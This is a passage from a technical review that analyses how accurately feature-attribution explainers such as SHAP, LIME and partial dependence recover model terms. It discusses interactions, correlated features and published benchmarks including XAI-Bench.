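Below the threshold, nearly every new pair merges two groups into one, and nearly every new triple merges three. At the threshold, the largest group among n active features has on the order of n^(2/3) features, the scale that *Largest components in random hypergraphs* (2014) gives for the transition. When n is 1,024, that is around 100 features.

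The percentages vary between random models. With 100 active features, a variance formula from Behrisch and colleagues implies standard deviations of about 5 percentage points for the 55% and 3.5 for the 76%. The theory is for large networks, so it is only a rough guide to models with a dozen active features. It also assumes that none of the generator's interactions can be split into smaller terms, but some can.

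### What this implies for the published trend

Carmichael and Scheirer report that explanations get worse as interactions become more numerous and as their order rises from two to three. The random-graph calculation shows that both changes also alter the comparison itself by reducing the number of groups. At the highest setting, moving from pairs to triples cuts the number of groups per 100 active features from about 50 to 24. Raising the number of triples per feature from 0.167 to 0.5 cuts it from 67 to 24.

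The effect of grouping on the measured error depends on the explainer. If all 100 contributions are 0.1 too high, putting 76 of the features in one group raises the Euclidean distance from 1 to 7.6. Partial dependence's error would be inflated in this way if its curves were uncentred, because a positive average prediction would raise every contribution.

Merging has the opposite effect on SHAP's sampling errors. SHAP's contributions must add up to a fixed total, so errors inside the large group offset errors outside it. If the errors are otherwise independent, putting 76 of 100 features into one group lowers the distance by about 35%. The published rise could therefore understate how fast SHAP's sampling errors grow with the number of interactions. But errors from condensed background data can all have the same sign, and merging would inflate those.

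The plots average over models with different group structures, so they can't show how large these effects were. It would be fairer to count the groups in each released model and compare only models with similar structures.

### The Sum-of-Parts bounds

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how accurate any explanation with one number per feature can be, whichever method produces it. The analysis covers neural networks that compute their prediction as a sum of contributions. Its theorems concern products of features and so apply to interactions, although the paper describes the results as about correlated features.

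Let αᵢ be the contribution of feature i, and let S be a subset of the features. Absent features are set to zero. For a model f and an input x, the two kinds of error are

insertion error = |f(only S present) − f(nothing present) − Σ αᵢ|

deletion error = |f(x) − f(S removed) − Σ αᵢ|

where both sums cover the features in S. The total error adds up the errors for all 2ᵈ subsets.

You et al. start with a monomial, the product of all d features, at an input where every feature is 1. Inserting features changes the output only when all of them are present, so an explanation that assigns zero to every feature is wrong only for the full set, and its total insertion error is 1. Deletion is much harder to explain because removing any feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. The contributions in every non-empty subset would have to sum to 1, which is impossible with two or more features.

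The second case is a binomial, the sum of two products that each use two thirds of the features and have one third of the features in common. With six features, it is x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₃x₄x₅x₆. In this case, even the total insertion error can't be made small.

In both cases, finding the best contributions is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the total. You and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for each d, but they do not prove a formula for how it grows. They solved the problems for d from 2 to 20, fitted curves to the results and conjectured that the least totals grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(0.665d) for monomial deletion and e^(0.198d) for binomial insertion.

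A direct calculation confirms exponential growth in both cases. For the monomial, symmetry allows all the contributions to be equal, and the best shared value gives a minimum total of C(d, d/2) − 1 when d is even. At d = 20 this is 184,755, close to the fitted curve.

For the binomial, take a feature i that both products share, and pair each subset containing it with the same subset without it. Let p be the model's output for the first subset. The output for the second is zero, so the two errors add up to at least |p − αᵢ|. Since p is zero for most pairs, the sum of these bounds is smallest at αᵢ = 0, where it equals 2^(d/3 + 1). Assigning zero to every feature achieves this total, so this total is the minimum whenever d is a multiple of three and at least six. The fitted curve is slightly too high for the binomial, giving about 139 at d = 18, where the minimum is 128.

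| d | Subsets | Least monomial deletion total | Average per subset | Least binomial insertion total | Average per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 19 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 923 | 0.23 | 32 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 48,619 | 0.19 | 128 | 0.0005 |

The total errors grow exponentially, but the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset falls. The growth in the totals comes from counting more subsets, so it doesn't by itself support the conclusion You et al. draw from it, that models with one term per feature can't handle high-dimensional data.

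The impossibility holds, but the best explanations are strange. The best explanation of the binomial under the insertion test gives every feature zero. The best explanation of a monomial under the deletion test gives each feature about 2/d, so the contributions sum to about 2 when the prediction is 1. Shapley values of 1/d lie between zero and 2/d, and their average error for a monomial with many features is about 0.5 on both tests.

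The bounds also provide little information about the number of interactions. A single product of two thirds of the features, with the remaining features as dummies, already has a least insertion total of 2^(d/3). Adding the overlapping product only doubles this total.

Some explanations assign numbers to groups of features. You et al. prove that, for a polynomial whose terms use m different sets of features, such an explanation needs at most m numbers to bring the total insertion and deletion errors to zero. A twenty-way product needs one number, and a sum of fifty pairwise products needs fifty. Once the groups are known, the length of the explanation depends on the number of interactions and not on their order. This result relies on setting absent features to zero, which makes a product zero when any of its factors is removed. With non-zero replacement values, part of the product would remain,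 and the explanation would need more terms.

### A study of rule complexity

Yalcin and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP on strings generated by increasingly complex grammars, or sets of rules. They measured complexity by the number of rules, excluding those that produce nothing. For each of four string lengths, they varied this number from 20 to 60, using 100 random grammars with 10,000 strings each.

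Both explainers picked out fewer of the correct symbols as the number of rules increased, and the classifier they were explaining also became less accurate. The table gives the correlation between each accuracy and the number of rules, for each string length.

| Accuracy of | Length 20 | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| SHAP | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
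| LIME | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

SHAP scored higher than LIME throughout, by 37% on average. In a repeat of the test with four symbols instead of two, all three measures fell again. A correlation shows how consistently a score falls, not how far, so LIME's weaker correlations for long strings don't mean that its scores fell less with complexity there. The correlations are also between averages, and such correlations tend to be much stronger than those for individual datasets.

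The result is hard to interpret because the classifier's performance declined. Even an explainer that described the weaker classifier perfectly would score lower for missing any part of the rule the classifier had not learned.

The number of rules is also a poor measure of the number of interactions, because many rules only arrange other rules and add no symbols. In a related experiment, Yalcin and colleagues limited fragments to at most two symbols. An alphabet of 0 and 1 then allows only six fragments. If the same limit applied here, most of the extra rules could not have introduced new patterns. Some may have repeated an existing fragment. The label would then depend on which rule produced the fragment, since a string is positive only if a single rule was used often enough. No classifier could determine which rule was used from the string alone, and this could explain part of the fall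 in accuracy.

### Tests that vary the number alone

Running the explainer on the true function instead of the classifier would ensure that any error comes from the explanation method. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does this in a benchmark for detecting interactions among eight features, then repeats the tests on a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network fitted to noisy samples. The same two-stage design would suit Yalcin and colleagues' strings.

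Other recent tests vary the strength of interactions or change several things at once. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) combines an additive signal and a pure-interaction signal using an adjustable weight. When the features are independent, the weight sets the additive share exactly. *CAS* (2026) multiplies three fixed interactions by 0, 1 or 1.8. Going from 0 to 1 increases both the number of interactions and their strength, while going from 1 to 1.8 increases only their strength.

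*AGOP-IxG* (2026) scores LIME and SHAP on a linear task, a sparse task and a task with interactions. The model's test accuracy was 92% on the linear task and 84% on the interaction task, so the explainers were again applied to models of different quality. For the interaction task, the paper treats each feature's value multiplied by its gradient as the correct attribution, which favours explainers that approximate the tangent.

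As of October 2026, no published test appears to vary the number of interactions while holding everything else constant. Such a test would be simple to build. It could use a model with 64 features, keep all the main effects, and vary the number of product terms from 1 to 32, with each product using two features that no other product uses. Dividing each product by the square root of the number of products would keep the total variance from interactions the same.

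The calculations above predict almost no change in the typical Euclidean error as the number of interactions grows. Partial dependence would miss every product, but each product would get smaller as more were added, so the combined error would stay about the same. Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions and the full background data would make no sampling error at any setting. A clear rise in error would mean that the number of interactions matters in some way these calculations omit.

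## Correlated features and models trained on real data

Carmichael and Scheirer drew every feature of their 2,000 synthetic models independently, but real features are usually correlated. For example, larger houses tend to have more rooms. Correlation can change an explanation even when the model, the number of features and the interactions stay the same, so a poor explanation of a real model doesn't by itself show that the synthetic trends carry over.

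### Independent and conditional replacement

Kernel SHAP, partial dependence and LIME all alter some features without adjusting the others. For a house-price model, this can produce a one-room flat with the floor area of a mansion. The training data contain no such flat, so the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Explainers that sample correlated features independently often create rows that would be rare in the real data. Suppose two normally distributed features each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In 95% of real rows, their values differ by less than 0.88. If an explainer keeps one value and draws the other independently, the two differ by more than 0.88 in over half of the altered rows.

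Two models that agree on every real input can have different explanations. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the real data, the models x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ make the same predictions on that data. Suppose both features average zero and equal 1 for the input being explained. An explainer that replaces each feature independently gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 1 and 0 in the first model, and 6 and −5 in the second. Each explanation describes its model's formula correctly, but both formulas fit the training data equally well.

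Conditional replacement, which draws absent features to fit the known ones, avoids unrealistic inputs and gives each feature 0.5 in both models. However, it also gives credit to features that the model ignores, as with the copied feature earlier. Take the model x₁ and an unused feature x₂ whose correlation with x₁ is ρ. If both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the coalition {2} has the value ρx₂, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. The Shapley values are

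φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂ = ρx₂/2

With ρ = 0.8 and both features equal to 1, x₁ gets 0.6 and the unused feature gets 0.4.

This explains how SHAPR, the conditional version of Kernel SHAP, can score badly against a model's own terms even when its estimates are correct. MatchEffects puts x₁ and x₂ in separate groups with true sums of 1 and 0. The exact conditional Shapley values are at a Euclidean distance of 0.57 and a cosine distance of 0.17 from these sums. More samples or a better estimate of the conditional distribution would not help, because SHAPR estimates the conditional Shapley values rather than the model's terms.

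The same argument can't explain SHAPR's poor results on Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic models, because the features there were independent.

### XAI-Bench

Liu and colleagues designed XAI-Bench to let researchers control the correlation between features. Its main generator draws normally distributed features and gives every pair the same correlation, ρ. It then computes labels from the features in one of four ways. Linear, piecewise constant and non-linear additive labels are sums of one-feature functions, so they contain no interactions. Piecewise linear labels use one set of weights when the features sum to a positive number and another set otherwise, which makes every feature interact with the rest.

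Liu and colleagues trained linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks on these data and explained them with SHAP, SHAPR, LIME, MAPLE and several other methods. Three of their five metrics were described earlier: the removal test called faithfulness, the retraining test and the correlation with exact Shapley values. The fourth, monotonicity, measures whether the features' effects follow their claimed order of importance when the features are added in that order. The fifth, infidelity, compares the change in the model's output when noise is added to the features with the change that the explanation implies.

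The table gives average scores over ten trials for a neural network trained on non-linear additive data with ρ = 0.5. Higher scores are better, except for infidelity.

| Metric | Random weights | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| Correlation with Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 |
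| Retraining | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Infidelity | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

SHAPR's high correlation with the exact Shapley values is expected, because the benchmark, like SHAPR, computes Shapley values with conditional replacement. On monotonicity, every explainer scores about the same as random weights.

The metrics can also give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues simulated wine data with the same correlations as a real 11-feature dataset and trained a decision tree on the simulated data. SHAPR again matched the exact Shapley values best, with a correlation of 0.945, compared with 0.825 for SHAP. But on the retraining test SHAPR scored 0.549, below the 0.698 for random weights.

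### Why faithfulness falls as correlation rises

Explanations generally became less faithful as Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between features, ρ. On linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 when features were independent, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99. MAPLE was more stable on the non-linear additive and piecewise constant data.

Part of this fall comes from the faithfulness metric, which removes a feature by averaging the output over the values that feature could take, given the values of all the others. When features are strongly correlated, the others almost determine its value, so removing it changes the output very little.

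For example, at the input (1, 1.1, 0.9), the features of the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ contribute 3, 2.2 and 0.9 whatever their correlation, provided they average zero. If the features are independent, removing each one changes the output by these amounts, so faithfulness is 1. If ρ is 0.99, the expected value of each missing feature is 0.4975 times the sum of the other two. Removing x₁, x₂ and x₃ then changes the output by 0.02, 0.31 and 0.14, and faithfulness falls to −0.31 even though the model, input and explanation are unchanged.

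Each level of correlation (ρ) also required new data and a newly trained model, so the plots show the combined effect of changes in the metric, the model and the explanation. The same problem could affect Alkhonini and Fkih's finding, also from XAI-Bench, that correlation mattered more than the choice of explainer.

The conditional sampling may also contain an error. Liu and colleagues' formula for the conditional covariance has a plus sign where it should have a minus. If the code follows the formula, replacement values vary more as the correlation rises, when they should vary less. This would not affect the results for linear models, which depend only on the average replacement value, but it could distort those for the other models.

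### Four real datasets

Carmichael and Scheirer also explained models trained on four real datasets: Boston (house prices), COMPAS (reoffending), FICO (repayment of home-equity credit) and a reduced version of MNIST, with 12-by-10-pixel images of four of the ten handwritten digits.

Carmichael and Scheirer built the models as sums of separate terms so that they would know the true contributions. For the tabular data, they trained generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks with a separate sub-network for each term. The MNIST model was a convolutional network (CNN) that processed pixels in separate pairs. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explained and true contributions.

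| Dataset and model | SHAP | SHAPR | MAPLE | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.652 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.863 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.274 | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.270 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
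| MNIST, CNN | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.318 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP was the most accurate explainer on every model, as it was on the synthetic ones. Its largest error was on MNIST, which has the most features. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the difficulty of MNIST to its dimensionality and its interactions, but one image model is not enough to separate these causes. All the interactions in the MNIST model are pairwise, so if SHAP sampled coalitions with their complements, neither the number of pixels nor the number of interactions would cause sampling error. The condensed background data could still cause error.

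LIME's errors show no such trend. Its distance was 0.253 for the 120 pixels of MNIST and 0.709 for the Boston GAM, which had about 13 features.

Comparing the two models of each tabular dataset is more informative, because Carmichael and Scheirer gave both models the same main effects and interactions, and the features and their correlations were also the same. LIME's distance was still about four times as large for the GAM as for the neural network on Boston, five times on FICO and 13 times on COMPAS. The number of features, the interactions in the design and the correlations can't explain these differences, so they must come from the functions that the models learned or from the scoring method.

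Constant offsets in the model's terms are a plausible cause. Training an additive model doesn't determine how to divide a constant among its terms, so a term's average can be far from zero. The test corrects for these averages when scoring SHAP and SHAPR, but not when scoring the other explainers.

The results fit this explanation. Partial dependence, LIME and MAPLE don't get this correction, and all three did worse on the GAM than on the neural network for every dataset. SHAPR does get it and did better on the GAM. Carmichael and Scheirer also observed that some explained curves had the right shape but were too high or too low throughout.

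Some of the errors were not offsets. In the Boston neural network, one feature was based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP traced its effect on the predicted price fairly closely, but MAPLE missed the effect and LIME recovered only its average. An auditor who relied on MAPLE or LIME could have missed the model's use of race.

### What the additive design limits

The earlier result on group sums predicts SHAP's near-perfect scores, even for correlated features. The test therefore confirms that SHAP's estimation error was small on these tabular models, but it doesn't show how well SHAP would describe an ordinary neural network.

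The additive design also removes most of the harm from unrealistic inputs. Replacing the number of rooms independently of floor area can create an unusual combination, but each single-feature sub-network still receives a value that occurs in the data. Only the sub-networks for interactions can receive unrealistic combinations. An ordinary network, by contrast, combines all the features in its first layer.

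Interactions were scarce in at least one dataset, Boston. Its overlap score was 0.979, exactly the score of a model with 13 main effects and a single pairwise interaction. The errors of LIME and MAPLE on Boston are therefore probably weak evidence of how interactions affect their accuracy.

### Contributions that add up but are wrong

The sum of an explanation's feature contributions is easy to check on any real model because the check doesn't require knowing the model's terms. But with d features, the sum leaves d − 1 contributions undetermined.

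*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true relationship is x₁ + 3x₂. At the input (2, 4), the features contribute 2 and 12. Weights of 7 and 0 instead of 1 and 3 would give contributions of 14 and 0. Both explanations add up to 14, but only the correct weights predict how the output changes when x₂ changes.

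Their paper concerns networks that generate their own explanations as a new set of linear weights for each input. In a synthetic experiment, one such network had a mean squared error of 0.0115, close to the true model's 0.0100. But its weights for the two features were −0.005 and 0.009, while their true local effects were 0.667 and 0.905. The network's predictions came almost entirely from the intercept, which varied with the input.

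Hammer and colleagues corrected this by also requiring each input's weights to predict the network's output at nearby points. The weights rose to 0.656 and 0.913, and the prediction error hardly changed. The researchers created the nearby points by interpolating between real data points, so the correction would not work for perfectly correlated features. If x₂ is a copy of x₁, every interpolated point also has x₁ = x₂, so x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ give the same prediction at every point.

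Carmichael and Scheirer warned in their 2021 preprint that post hoc explainers can also produce an accurate total while getting the contributions of individual features wrong. On the real datasets, they compared how well each explainer's total matched the prediction with how well its contributions matched the true ones. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 to 1. The correlations for COMPAS and FICO were each calculated from four explainers, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking would lower a perfect correlation to 0.8. A total that matches the prediction is not evidence that Kernel SHAP's contributions are right, because the method forces them to add up to the prediction.

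### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

A stricter test is to use an explanation to predict the model's output on new cases. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* applies this test to models that need not be additive. It turns each explanation into one curve per feature, adds the curves and measures how much of the variance in the model's predictions the sum reproduces on unseen data.

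Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) already produce curves. ALE adds up the average changes in output over narrow intervals of a feature, which avoids most unrealistic combinations of feature values. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, the study sorts each feature's contributions into 20 bins by the feature's value, averages each bin and joins the averages with straight lines. Another version multiplies each curve by a fitted coefficient.

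The study used 13 real datasets, four types of model and 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the average share of variance that each method's curves reproduced.

| Method | Curves as given | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

With the curves as given, SHAP was clearly best and LIME clearly worst, while the difference between ALE and partial dependence could easily be due to chance. The study excluded a dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that the result dominated the averages. Partial dependence would have done worse if that dataset had been included.

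Rescaling closed most of LIME's gap, so many of its curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat. The study attributes this flatness to LIME's penalty on large coefficients. LIME's default kernel would also flatten curved relationships. For a main effect of x², where x is standard normal, the earlier formula implies that LIME's curve has the right shape but only 36% of the correct height with eight features, and 6% with 57. The study's datasets had between five and 57 columns, so if the kernel is the main cause, rescaling should help LIME more on the datasets with more columns.

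### What the criterion measures

SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on correlation between features. The study proves that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive approximation of a model. On five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, SHAP was better by 0.096 and won on 12 of the 13 datasets.

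A pure interaction shows how correlation can help SHAP. Take the model x₁x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Partial dependence again gives two flat curves. SHAP gives each feature ½(x₁x₂ − ρ). Among real rows with a given x₁, the average of x₂ is ρx₁, so SHAP's curve for x₁ is

½ρ(x₁² − 1)

and the curve for x₂ has the same form. Together, they reproduce a share of the variance equal to

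ρ²(3 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

This is 0% for independent features, 55% at ρ = 0.5 and 92% at ρ = 0.8. But the parabolic curve misrepresents the effect of x₁. If x₁ changes while x₂ stays fixed, the output follows a straight line with slope x₂.

The criterion therefore measures how well a set of curves predicts the model's output for realistic inputs. It doesn't measure whether the curves recover the model's terms or predict the effect of changing one feature, and describing an interaction doesn't improve the score. SHAPR's misplaced credit in the earlier example and SHAP's parabola here both arise because one feature carries information about another. MatchEffects would penalise the misplaced credit, whereas the parabola improves the induced predictor.

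The real datasets may also have been fairly easy to describe with one curve per feature. On the classification tasks, an additive model trained directly on the outcomes had an area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.900, compared with an average of 0.917 for the original models. Models whose accuracy depends heavily on interactions would be a harder test.

### Separating the causes in real data

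The four datasets in Carmichael and Scheirer's table differ in their features, correlations and interactions, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most. Comparisons within one dataset are more useful.

The effect of dimensionality is the easiest to isolate. A tester can add columns of random noise to the data, leave the model unchanged and explain the same predictions again. The original features keep their correlations and interactions, so any change in the explanation comes from the extra columns. For LIME, the default kernel alone should visibly change the explanation.

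Correlation leaves a trace in the partial dependence curves. With independent features and enough data, rescaling them can't improve their predictions, however strong the interactions are. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tested this on synthetic data. At every interaction strength, rescaling changed the score by less than half a per cent for boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and lowered it slightly for random forests. The improvement with correlated features was:

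| Correlation | Improvement from rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1% to 2% |
| 0.60 | 4% to 18% |
| 0.85 | 4% to 59% |

Rescaling can therefore show that correlation is distorting the curves, but not how strong the correlation is. At a correlation of 0.85, the improvement was 59% for a neural network and 4% for a random forest. The study suggests, without having tested it directly, that neural networks extrapolate to extreme values for unrealistic inputs, whereas a forest's outputs stay within the range of its leaf values.

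Interactions are much harder to separate from correlation. If x₂ is a copy of x₁, the product x₁x₂ and the main effect x₁² are identical on every real row. A tester can distinguish them by giving the model an input such as (1, −1), but the result describes behaviour that never occurs on real data. When the correlation is 0.8, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction if one averages over all combinations of values, but over realistic combinations at least 92% of its variance is additive. The share of a model's output that comes from interactions therefore depends on which inputs one averages over, and this cannot be determined from the model alone.
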